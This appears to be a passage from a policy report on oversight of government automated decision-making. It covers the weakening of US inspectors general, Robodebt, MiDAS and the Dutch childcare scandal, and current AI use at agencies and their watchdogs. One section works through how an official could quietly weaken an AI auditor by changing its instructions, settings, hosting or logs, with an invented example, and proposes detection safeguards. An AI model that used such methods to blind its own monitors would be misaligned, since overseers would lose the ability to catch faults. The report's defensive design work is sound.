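In practice, IGs depend on their agencies to hand over records. The Department of Homeland Security delayed or refused its IG's requests more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing "management preference", according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*. At the Education Department, the acting IG complained to the secretary about "unreasonable denials and delays" during a review of staff cuts, and soon lost the post. The finished report includes a section on how this limited the review. In another review, the department would not give the IG's office an organisation chart.

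GAO had the same trouble with DOGE, the cost-cutting team that the president set up in January 2025. It reviewed six agencies and could not establish how much access DOGE had to their computer systems, or whether anyone had followed the security rules. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that two agencies had challenged GAO's authority to investigate. The White House budget office had already told agencies not to "feel compelled to cooperate at all with GAO", as Dorgelo and colleagues note. An overseer would also need records of who entered a system, and what they did there, to audit an AI agent.

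The ban on editing reports applies to the agency, so an IG can still remove material from a report. Cheryl Mason was senior adviser to the Veterans Affairs secretary before the president made her the department's IG. According to NOTUS, which obtained drafts, she removed sections on how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting the department. Mason says those sections were outside the report's scope. She also ended the office's early public alerts about urgent problems. Two people told NOTUS that the secretary's office had complained about the alerts, and Mason called them burdensome and not impactful. She says her office is still independent and that she alone makes the final decisions.

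Much of this account comes from unnamed employees, though Mason confirmed several of the changes. It also shows that merit selection guarantees little. The Act does not define "demonstrated ability", and for presidential appointees the Senate's vote is the main test of it. Without a vote, that test is missing, and in October 2025, 28 of the posts that need Senate confirmation had no confirmed IG.

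### The case for a closer relationship

The White House told NOTUS that the president is restoring "integrity and transparency" and that his nominees are highly qualified. In October 2025, the budget office withheld money from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains IGs' staff and supports their work. A spokesperson for the office said that IGs had "become corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public". Dorgelo and colleagues say the office offered no evidence for this. Dorgelo, the lead author, worked there under President Biden.

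Some officials now running OIGs like the new arrangement. Newhouse (2026), in *Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time..."*, reported that one acting IG thinks there has never been a better time to do the job, because of the administration's interest in fraud. The acting IG for housing, a career official, told staff that Congress meant an IG's independence "to lessen friction, not increase friction".

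An IG investigating a dishonest contractor needs the agency's data and help, and gets both more easily when the secretary wants the same result. The secretary is less likely to want that when the agency itself is at fault. If the agency's model wrongly denies claims, the agency saves money, and an IG who wants to avoid conflict with it has a reason to investigate something else.

A bad IG is also hard to deal with. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that GAO found flaws in the system that oversees IGs. A committee of the council looks into complaints against IGs, but it can only recommend action. In 2024 it found that the Homeland Security IG had abused his authority and committed substantial misconduct, and recommended that the president consider removing him. He was one of the few IGs the president kept in January 2025. A bill in the House would abolish the council and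 give some of its work to the White House budget office.

### The same safeguards for an AI auditor

An official who wants a weaker AI auditor does not have to fire anyone. The safeguards would have to cover different decisions:

| Safeguard for an IG | Decision it would have to cover for an AI auditor |
|---|---|
| Selection on merit | Who picks the model, and on what evidence |
| Freedom to choose what to examine | Who writes its instructions |
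| Separate budget request | Who pays for it, and whose computers it runs on |
| Notice before removal | Who approves updates and changes to its settings |
| Access to records | Who holds the activity records |
| Reports the agency may not edit | Who receives its findings, and in what form |

Merit selection might work better for software than it has for people. Before buying a model, an OIG can test two of them on the same 1,000 files and count their mistakes, which nobody can do with two candidates for IG. The scores would measure only ability. Integrity depends more on the supplier and on whether it also hopes to sell to the agency, which is one reason to consider a vendor other than the agency's.

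An AI auditor is most exposed through its instructions. When Mason removed the sections on doctors, the staff who had written them knew what was missing, and drafts reached reporters. If an AI auditor's instructions put staffing outside its scope, it will never write about staffing, so there will be no draft to leak. The IG should write the instructions, and an outside body such as GAO should hold a dated copy of every version.

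Budget cuts can also affect an AI auditor faster than an OIG. An OIG that loses a tenth of its budget usually shrinks over months, but if somebody cuts an AI auditor's computing budget by 90%, it can check only one claim in ten from the next day. The IG's separate budget request might not reveal this drop in coverage, because it need not show how many cases the money will cover. Requiring the request to state that number would help.

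Whoever hosts an oversight system can stop it. When the council of IGs lost its funding, its website went down, along with more than two dozen OIG websites that it ran, which offered resources for whistleblowers. This cut off part of those IGs' contact with the public without anyone having to dismiss them. An AI auditor on an agency's servers would be similarly vulnerable because an agency administrator could slow it down, close its connection to a database or switch it off for maintenance.

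### A change that nobody has to announce

In the earlier invented case, an AI auditor catches 900 of the 1,000 faults in a million decisions and produces 20,880 flags in all. Suppose that 400 of the faults are denials in which the agency's model could not open a scanned letter, and that an official adds one line to the AI auditor's instructions telling it to treat any document that cannot be opened as not submitted.

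Under this rule, the AI auditor stops flagging those 400 denials, even though the rule looks technical and whoever wrote it might believe that it is.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Total flags | 20,880 | 20,520 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 540 |
| Faults missed | 100 | 460 |
| Faults found by reading 500 flags | 22 | 13 |

The total number of flags falls by less than 2%, too little for anyone to notice. Staff who read 500 of them find fewer faults and naturally conclude that the agency has improved. The IG is still in office, the agency has not edited any reports, and nobody has notified Congress because the law doesn't require it.

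The OIG can easily detect the change by running the old and new instructions on the same claims. The old instructions produce 360 flags that the new ones don't, all concerning letters that the agency's model failed to open. Reading a dozen would be enough to see the pattern. A sensible rule would require this comparison before any change to the AI auditor takes effect. It would also require that the result go to GAO and Congress, with the reasons for the change and the name of the official who approved it.

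Some changes that make the auditor miss more faults are good ideas, so Congress could not ban them all. Suppose that raising the level of suspicion needed for a flag cut the detection rate from 90% to 30% and the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1%. An office with time to read 500 flags would then find about 115 faults instead of 22. The value of the change depends on how many flags the office can read, so the official should have to explain it. To avoid delaying every small correction, the 30-day waiting period could apply only when a change removes more than a set number of correct flags on a fixed collection of test claims.

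Supplier updates need the same treatment, because a new model version can have the same effect as a new instruction without anyone at the agency intending it. An OIG that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep the old version until it has made the comparison. If it rents the model, the supplier may withdraw the old version first, unless the contract forbids this.

After January 2025 it would be naive to rely on a notice rule alone. But if someone has kept the claim files and the earlier version of the AI auditor, an OIG can rerun the audit for a lost month, whereas a court cannot recover the investigations that a dismissed IG would have opened in that time.

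Congress may also have a stronger constitutional basis for requiring that changes to audit software be tested and reported. *Slaughter* is about removing officials, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. The requirement looks much more like one of those rules than like job protection. Giving GAO a veto over the changes would be riskier, because GAO is part of the legislative branch, and the Court held in 1986 that Congress cannot give executive powers to GAO's head.

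### Who holds the activity records

The right to see records doesn't help if the agency never made them, has deleted them or won't hand them over, and each of these problems needs a different solution.

To expose deletion or later editing, an agency can chain its log entries together. A computer gives each entry *r*ᵢ a fingerprint *h*ᵢ, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

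H is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string, or fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. If someone alters Monday's entries, Monday's fingerprint and all the later ones change. An OIG that received Friday's fingerprint on Friday can recalculate the chain and see that the result does not match the fingerprint it received.

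The chain can't reveal an action that never entered the log. To find one, the OIG has to compare the log with outside evidence, such as the number of decision letters the agency posted. The chain is also useless if the agency refuses to produce the log, because the fingerprint does not contain the entries. Refusal looks like a more pressing danger than forgery, given what happened at Homeland Security, at Education and in GAO's DOGE review.

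The OIG therefore needs its own full copy, which it receives as the agency's systems create each entry and which the agency cannot change. But a second store of medical files and bank details is a second target for thieves and a temptation to officials, so the OIG would have to encrypt it, restrict who can open it and log everyone who does.

The AI auditor produces records too, including its instructions, settings, version history and every flag. The OIG should not hold the only copy, because the IG could be the person who weakened the auditor. GAO could hold a duplicate.

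These records would also help deliver findings. The Cabinet OIGs' regular reports on the second half of fiscal year 2025, which passed through the agency heads, took an average of 106 days to become public. That was twice as long as usual, though the shutdown probably explains part of the delay. The Homeland Security report took nine months. Software could send its flags to Congress the same day, but most would be false alarms, and a committee that received 20,000 flags would soon stop reading them. Faults that a person has confirmed would be more useful, along with a count of the flags that staff closed and the reasons for closing them. Congress could then see whether an IG had left a confirmed problem out of a report.

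### What the auditing standards would require

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, contains a method for judging such arrangements. Auditors must be independent and must also look independent to a reasonable, informed outsider. The standards list seven threats to independence: self-interest, self-review, bias, familiarity, undue influence, taking part in management, and the auditor's position within the government. Auditors must identify any threats, decide how serious they are and apply safeguards. If no safeguard is sufficient, they must decline the audit or, if the law requires them to carry it out, disclose the problem.

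The invented instruction about unopened documents would be undue influence if it came from the agency. The standards' examples of undue influence include outside interference with the choice of audit procedures or transactions to examine, and pressure to do less work to save money. An official with access to an AI auditor's settings could do any of these things quickly. An OIG that did not control its own auditor's settings would have to disclose this in its reports, which would at least warn readers.

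A good AI auditor could create a less obvious threat to independence. The agency might ask to run its draft decisions through the auditor before issuing them. Claimants would benefit immediately, and the OIG would find it hard to defend a refusal. But the tool would then be part of the programme, and the OIG would later have to audit decisions its own tool had approved. It would be both reviewing its own work and taking part in management. The agency could also adjust its model until the auditor stopped flagging its decisions, even where the auditor was wrong. The OIG could avoid some of this by lending the agency one system and auditing with a different one that the agency never sees.

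The standards apply to auditors and their organisations, so they do not certify software. An OIG that publishes a finding from an AI auditor is still responsible for having enough sound evidence to support it.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have begun to set terms for outside evaluators who work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), four outside assessors can publish independently, but the company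 can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An IG has a stronger legal position than METR on access and editing. METR has its access because Anthropic agreed to it, and it cannot subpoena anyone. But Anthropic does not appoint METR's director, and although it could end the arrangement if METR's staff published something unwelcome, it could not dismiss them. The president, by contrast, can replace an IG with an adviser to the official the IG is supposed to audit.

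GAO comes closest to combining the two. It has a statutory right to records, and the president cannot fire its head. A few GAO employees could work inside an agency on terms like METR's, with a live view of the agency model's logs and the AI auditor's settings. Two of the six agencies in the DOGE review disputed GAO's authority when it requested records, so it would be wise to set up that access before a dispute arises.

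## Automated benefit programmes that failed and what their auditors found

An overseer can be independent of an agency and still fail to stop it from harming people. Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands wrongly pursued tens or even hundreds of thousands of people for benefit money, with software doing some or nearly all of the work. Official overseers examined all three programmes. In at least two of them, errors were so common that overseers could have found them by checking a handful of files. Overseers asking the wrong questions, and agencies ignoring or misleading them, did more damage than checking too few decisions, which is the problem AI auditors would solve best.

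### How Robodebt raised debts

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2004 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with employers' reports to the tax office, which produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest, and could demand evidence from employers. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, describes the scheme that replaced this work, which became known as Robodebt. After a pilot in 2015, the department began to introduce the fully automated version in September 2016. It worked like this:

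1. Software compared the earnings a person had reported with the tax office's figures.
2. If they differed, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures online, sometimes for work done six years earlier.
3. If the person did not reply or left gaps, it spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights of the job.
4. It recalculated the person's benefits from these averages and demanded the difference, in some cases with a 10% fee.

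Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of work and claims benefits for the other six, correctly reporting no earnings. If the employer's record covers the whole year, the software averages the pay to A$500 a fortnight and counts A$6,500 as unreported income from the months on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a later inquiry, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

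The department saved money largely by no longer asking employers for evidence. It expected to carry out 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, about 39 times as many as before. It could now accuse people with little effort, but it left them to establish what they had really earned, which was as hard as ever. A Senate committee's *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

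Nobody measured how many of the debts were wrong, and the answer depends on what counts as wrong. About 20% of the people who received a letter owed nothing after they explained the discrepancy. That figure excludes people who never replied, and people who accepted a correct annual total without realising that the software would average it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that averaging was neither accurate nor lawful as the department used it. By then the government had cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, so all of those debts were wrong by the legal standard.

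### What the Ombudsman asked for and received

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about Australian government departments. After hundreds of complaints about Robodebt, the office opened an investigation in January 2017, and Human Services paused the scheme to make improvements.

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for the policy. Its lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes what happened to that advice. On the day the investigators first met Social Services, an official there asked a department lawyer whether averaging would be lawful as a "last resort". The lawyer vaguely remembered being asked to find a legal basis for it. Eight days later she answered yes, but warned that her advice was general and did not cover where the income figures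 came from.

In February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging, past or present. The department's lawyers thought the request covered both pieces of advice, but the department sent only the new one. An investigator had noticed a line in a 2015 ministerial briefing about the need to change the law, and asked for the rest the next day. The department then sent the 2014 advice with a note saying that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Royal Commission found this was false. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, but it did not have enough admissible evidence to refer her for prosecution.

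Human Services received an outline of the Ombudsman's report. One official called this a great opportunity to "effectively co-write the report", and another wanted to remove problem areas, particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. Auditors commonly show drafts to the agency to catch mistakes, so sharing the outline was not improper in itself. The practice becomes risky when the investigators are short of time, as these were, and the agency knows far more about the system than they do.

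The report that Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, published in April 2017 contained strong evidence against averaging. It listed what happened to five people's debts when the department reassessed them:

| Complainant | First debt | Debt after reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ms H | A$5,875 | A$0 |
| Mr S | A$3,777 | A$0 |
| Ms G | A$2,914 | A$610 |
| Ms D | A$2,203 | A$332 |
| Ms B | A$1,442 | A$268 |

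These people had complained, so their cases do not show how common such errors were. Glenn asked whether the department had estimated how many debts were too high, learned that it had not, and suggested that it test "a sizeable sample". But his report called the debts accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS", and said that critics were wrong to treat the 20% figure as an error rate. Its eight recommendations covered matters such as letters and help for vulnerable people. The report did not question whether the scheme was lawful, although Glenn's office had already received the 2014 advice.

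According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission found that the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". The Commission also criticised Glenn for neither obtaining nor recommending outside legal advice. The scheme resumed, and in April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. The department had accepted all of them, so the investigation had gone well by the usual measure, which is whether an agency follows an auditor's advice.

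By August 2018, Social Services had received more legal advice, this time from an outside law firm, but was slow to share it with Human Services, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. Human Services later consulted the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September 2019 that it could not lawfully demand debts based solely on averaging. The government stopped the practice that November, 31 months after the Ombudsman's first report.

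### Fraud findings by computer in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. It decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. According to court records from later lawsuits, the software compared claims with employers' records and sent claimants an online questionnaire if the two did not match. If a claimant gave no satisfactory answer within ten days, the software recorded fraud and added a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. The agency designed the system to run without human oversight, according to the news site Bridge Michigan, and it flagged 40,000 people who had made valid claims.

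The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made by itself, and concluded that 93% were wrong. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it had also reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year from another batch of about 28,000.

The state's Auditor General published a critical audit in April 2016. By then, local journalists had reported on innocent people facing fines of tens of thousands of dollars, and the agency had said in the fall of 2015 that employees would start double-checking the software's findings. The auditors told the agency to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Clearer letters would have helped people defend themselves,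 but the more serious problem was that most of the software's accusations were false.

The agency kept using MiDAS, with changes, for years. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit. In December 2023 the agency was still waiting to replace the software, according to its own press release (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023)).

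A later state audit looked for the opposite kind of error and found that the agency had charged people too little. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that auditors examined 25 cases of misrepresentation and found that the agency had set the wrong penalty, or none, in 84% of them. The auditors blamed the way the agency had programmed its software and estimated that it might have missed $840 million in penalties. If they chose the 25 cases at random, the error rate among all such cases was almost certainly above 60%. So a tiny sample did expose a major fault in MiDAS.

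### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model to give applications a risk score, and officials checked those with high scores. If they found a mistake, they could demand the whole benefit back. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay all €10,000. This was the least automated of the three programmes, because officials used the software only to select applications for checking.

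Tens of thousands of parents faced such demands between 2004 and 2019, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office's use of nationality in its risk model was discriminatory.

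The number of victims is disputed, and there is no reliable error rate. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports a newspaper investigation's finding that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation had not been victims. Each got €30,000 or more, so the mistake would have cost at least €600 million. Officials had also warned about this. The government seems to have paid compensation without checking cases properly, as it had when it demanded money from parents.

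In 2017 the National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of about 230 families, concluded that the tax office had wronged them and recommended compensation. The conclusion was correct, but the tax office did not change its general practice until 2019. The courts did not force a change either, because for years they accepted that the law required full repayment.

NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found government, parliament and judges had all been "blind to people and law", and that the hunt for fraud had gone on largely unnoticed. But Renske Leijten, a member of parliament who campaigned for the parents, says in DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020) that it happened in plain sight and that nobody heeded warnings from ordinary civil servants. This weakens the hope that human staff will protect the public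 from bad orders, because employees who notice an abuse and object to it still need somebody with authority to listen.

### How few files would have been enough

The discovery sampling formula gives the number of randomly chosen files an auditor needs for a 99% chance of including at least one error:

| Share of findings that are wrong | Files needed |
|---|---|
| 93% (MiDAS, decided by software alone) | 2 |
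| 47.5% (MiDAS, the other batch) | 8 |
| 20% (Robodebt letters that led to no debt) | 21 |
| 1% (invented, for comparison) | 459 |

At a 93% error rate, the chance that two files were both sound was 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%. One error would not have proved much, since every large programme makes some. But an auditor could have read 20 files in a week, and there was a 99.8% chance that at least 15 of the 20 findings would be wrong, which no agency could have dismissed as bad luck.

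The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a wrong finding. A MiDAS file might have held only an employer's record, a questionnaire and no reply, which could look like a reasonable basis for suspicion. If an auditor who read only the files recognised one error in ten, they would need 48 files instead of two, which is still very few. An auditor who telephoned the claimants would have recognised many more of the errors.

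An auditor who checks only whether the software followed its own rules will miss faults in those rules or in the data they use, however large the sample. MiDAS correctly followed its rule of treating missing answers as fraud. Robodebt's averages were arithmetically correct. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), published three months after Glenn's report, acknowledged that the scheme had kept the old calculation but changed the information that went into it. An audit of the calculation alone would have found nothing wrong.

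Coverage was therefore a minor problem, except in Michigan, where an earlier review would have spared many people harm. Access was part of the problem in Australia, but it does not fully explain the failure. A department lawyer noted that the Ombudsman had made only an informal request and could have issued a formal notice, which would have left very few grounds for refusal. Investigators eventually got the crucial advice anyway, but they did not challenge the false explanation that came with it. In the Netherlands, the Ombudsman's report had too little effect.

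### What an AI auditor would have changed

The Australian department already had the data to test Robodebt before the launch. For years its staff had investigated about 20,000 cases annually, often with evidence from employers. An AI auditor could have applied averaging to those cases and compared the results with the debts that staff had established, which would have shown how often averaging produced a debt where none existed. A statistician could have done the same without AI, but the department had not asked for even a rough estimate.

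AI would have helped more with reading documents. The Ombudsman's investigators found their clue to the 2014 advice on page 10 of a briefing. With direct access to Social Services' legal files, an AI auditor might have found the advice on the first day. It could also have searched the tribunal's rulings on benefit appeals for repeated legal objections. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department set up a system to identify such rulings and that the tribunal's successor publish those with important legal conclusions. But if the AI auditor had seen only what officials chose to send, it would have read the same misleading note as everyone else. American agencies have also withheld records from their overseers.

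A government lawyer had already pointed out in 2014 that the law required actual fortnightly income, but no official was willing to ask directly whether the scheme was lawful and publish the answer. An AI auditor might have found the same problem by comparing every debt with the statute, and reported that the scheme was unlawful. But a lawyer who was asked a vague question in 2017 gave a vague answer, and an AI auditor could easily do the same if an official gave it vague instructions.

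The remit of any new auditor also needs care. The Royal Commission recommended a body to audit automated decisions for their technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. That list omits lawfulness, although a separate recommendation proposes a legal framework for automation. An AI auditor with only those four tasks could have correctly reported that Robodebt's website had become easier to use without checking whether the scheme was lawful.

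In Michigan, an AI auditor could have examined fraud findings from the first week and shown how many depended on a missing reply. The agency might then have stopped the practice within a month or two instead of after about two years. But somebody would still have had to contact the claimant or the employer to learn whether the claimant had lied. An AI auditor that treated silence as an admission, as MiDAS did, would have approved the findings and made them look more reliable.

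Comparing each decision with the law would have given a worse result in the Netherlands. The courts at the time held that the demands for full repayment were lawful, so an AI auditor that followed the courts would have passed them. It could have shown that officials were demanding thousands of euros over very small mistakes, or that the risk model singled out foreigners, but only if an overseer had told it to look for disproportionate or discriminatory treatment as well as breaches of the rules. The tax office would also have had to act on the findings, and it was slow to act on the Ombudsman's 2017 report.

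### How far the three cases apply

These programmes are famous because their failures became public. Overseers may have stopped other bad schemes before launch, and those would not have led to a royal commission. Other faulty programmes may still be running. The cases therefore show some ways oversight can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

These three cases also involve much simpler software than the models agencies are now adopting. Robodebt's averaging rule can be stated in one sentence, which a lawyer could compare with an Act of Parliament. A language model that assesses medical evidence has no such rule to read, and its errors may be rarer and more varied. Auditors who check only a handful of files might then find no errors, so checking more files would be more useful than it would have been in these cases.

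## How agencies and inspectors general use AI now

Most of the AI that federal agencies had documented by late 2026 answers questions, drafts text or picks out people for officials to investigate. Their overseers use AI for similar work, to help auditors read and write and to choose cases for investigators. AI that audits an agency's AI, which Caputo proposes, hardly appears in public documents.

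### AI at the tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2025 list includes 13 voice bots and chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions. They handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 tax season, up from about 5 million a year earlier. Another 43 uses concern tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. Most of them influence whom the IRS examines by producing a risk score or recommending an audit or investigation, but an official decides whether to open one.

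Between January and May 2025, the IRS lost many of the people who ran and checked its AI. Its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, and the team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff. That team then stopped checking the quality of entries in the AI inventory. GAO found problems in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of the listed uses had no stated benefit.

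The inventory also left out some systems. The criminal investigation unit had not listed the AI tools it used to gather online information for its cases. The agency also had not listed the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me was using any. Listed systems can also be hard to track. One entry covers three uses of the same model, which the IRS first used to choose tax returns for research audits and two other units now use to choose people to audit for suspected noncompliance. The IRS disagreed with GAO that these uses should have separate entries.

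Staff cuts also limited what the IRS could do with its AI. One official said the agency might not deploy a model that ranks tax returns for audit, because it might no longer have anyone to do the audits. Others warned that fewer audits would produce less data for training and updating such models. An OIG that replaced auditors with an AI auditor could likewise have nobody to read the system's flags and too few human findings to keep it accurate.

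GAO spent almost two years on this review, and the inventory it examined was nine months old when the report was published. By then the IRS had retired at least four of the AI uses that GAO discusses. The IRS agreed with all eight recommendations. It had suspended central reviews of AI uses in March 2025, and in February 2026 it resumed them for high-impact uses, with its own experts as reviewers.

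### Chat tools for veterans' care and fraud software for loans

Clinical staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. It classed 79 as clinical, and most of those were for writing notes about patients.

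VA had not classified either chat tool as high-impact, so it did not have to test them or monitor their effects as OMB requires for that category. It did classify Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that listens to appointments and drafts the notes, as high-impact. Staff used the chat tools for similar work. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

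The OIG had no good way to find out whether the tools had harmed anyone. VA does not mark the records that AI helped to write. Inspectors searched the system where staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because staff may report what happened to the patient without mentioning the tool or even knowing that it played a part. VA plans to add an AI category to the system and aims to act on the OIG's recommendations by April 2027.

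In January 2026, the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data analysis company, to pilot software for finding fraud in pandemic loans. SBA (2026) announced in July that Palantir's tools would flag anomalies and possible signs of coordinated schemes. Bracken reports that the SBA's OIG found the pilot missing from the agency's AI inventory and believes it is high-impact. SBA managers told the OIG that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the software could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent.

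The OIG also found in September that the SBA had no complete AI strategy and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and that it had not yet convened its AI governance board. The agency agreed to all six OIG recommendations. GAO had already recommended that the SBA set up procedures for reporting its AI uses. These findings are about paperwork and don't show whether the Palantir software flags the right people. But if the SBA accepts that its use of the software is high-impact, OMB's safeguards will apply.

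### Whether to keep a person in the loop

The IRS's risk scores still go to an official who makes the decision. Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department official, has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" and thinks the government no longer has the resources for it. According to Will, Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and then report back to staff.

Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and a minimal role. He would let them run without a person only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had a protected buffer zone within them. The agency would also have to monitor its networks and tools continuously.

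Rojas is a security lead, and these are sensible conditions for keeping an agent away from systems it should not touch. They would do much less about bad decisions, because a model that decides benefit claims needs permission to deny them, and network monitoring cannot distinguish a wrongful denial from a correct one.

Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands it over is still responsible for the consequences. Phogat was talking about responsibility and Rojas about resources, and both may be right, because an agency can be responsible for decisions that it no longer has enough staff to check. For high-impact uses, a staff shortage alone does not justify dropping the human oversight that OMB requires.

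### AI that helps auditors read and write

In September 2025, the Veterans Affairs OIG was using AI to transcribe and summarise interviews and was developing a chatbot to help staff find rules and directives, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025). By the June 2026 review, its healthcare inspectors were also using Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire answers and their own observations. They used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed, checked the output against the original material and edited the report themselves.

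*VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reported on the practice in September. The OIG used Copilot Chat again for a November review of how VA hospitals hold mental health patients against their will, according to *The VA Tracks Involuntary Mental Health Holds on Spreadsheets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). Only 48 of 133 facilities said they tracked these holds at all, and AI could not make up for the missing records.

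Comparing a summary with its source is a good way to catch invented statements, but it catches omissions only if the inspector rereads the whole source, which uses up much of the time the tool saved. VA OIG cites a 2025 study of AI-written clinical notes, in which Elham Asgari and colleagues found invented content at a rate of 1.5% and considered 44% of it serious. The notes also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. That works out to about 0.7% for serious inventions and 0.6% for serious omissions. The rates may differ for newer models and for interviews, but an inspector who asked the tool for the main points of 30 interviews could easily miss the one in which a nurse mentioned a suspicious death.

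VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists no high-impact uses as of November 2025. In the June review, the office explains that its healthcare inspectors do not use AI as the principal basis for decisions. VA and the SBA's managers had also concluded that their own tools were not high-impact. The OIG has a better case than either, because its inspectors reviewed the prompts and checked the output. Still, an auditor's summary can determine which evidence a reader sees, so it would be useful to know how often inspectors found that Copilot Chat had left something out.

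### AI that chooses cases

Overseers use their largest data tools to look for fraud. Congress set up the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a group of inspectors general, in 2020 to oversee pandemic spending. PRAC's *Advanced Data Analytics* describes a collection of more than a billion records from over 60 sources, which has supported more than 1,200 investigations by offices of inspector general and law enforcement agencies.

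One of PRAC's models assesses risk in a $91 billion programme at the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal body that insures private pensions. The corporation's OIG has used it to recover $261.9 million, according to PRAC's *Report to Congress* (2025). PRAC's software also mapped connections in the data for an investigation into Blueacorn, a company involved in pandemic loans. This helped expand the investigation from 210 potential subjects to 1,596, and the estimated loss rose from $13.6 million to $111.5 million. Both of Blueacorn's founders pleaded guilty and received ten-year sentences.

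These totals don't show how much investigators would have found without the software. But people reading loan files one at a time would have struggled to see so many connections, and the guilty pleas show that at least the founders were flagged correctly.

PRAC has since built a pilot "Fraud Prevention Engine" to screen applications before the government pays. PRAC's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) says developers trained the engine on about five million applications for SBA disaster loans. Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (2026) reports that PRAC's executive director, Ken Dieffenbach, told a House committee the engine would have flagged "at least tens of billions of dollars" in fraudulent claims if it had existed at the start of the pandemic. That estimate is generous, because the engine was trained on pandemic applications that did not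 yet exist at that point. Judging the engine would also require knowing how many honest applicants it would have delayed.

If inspectors general run the engine themselves, they may also end up reviewing their own work when they later audit the payments it passed.

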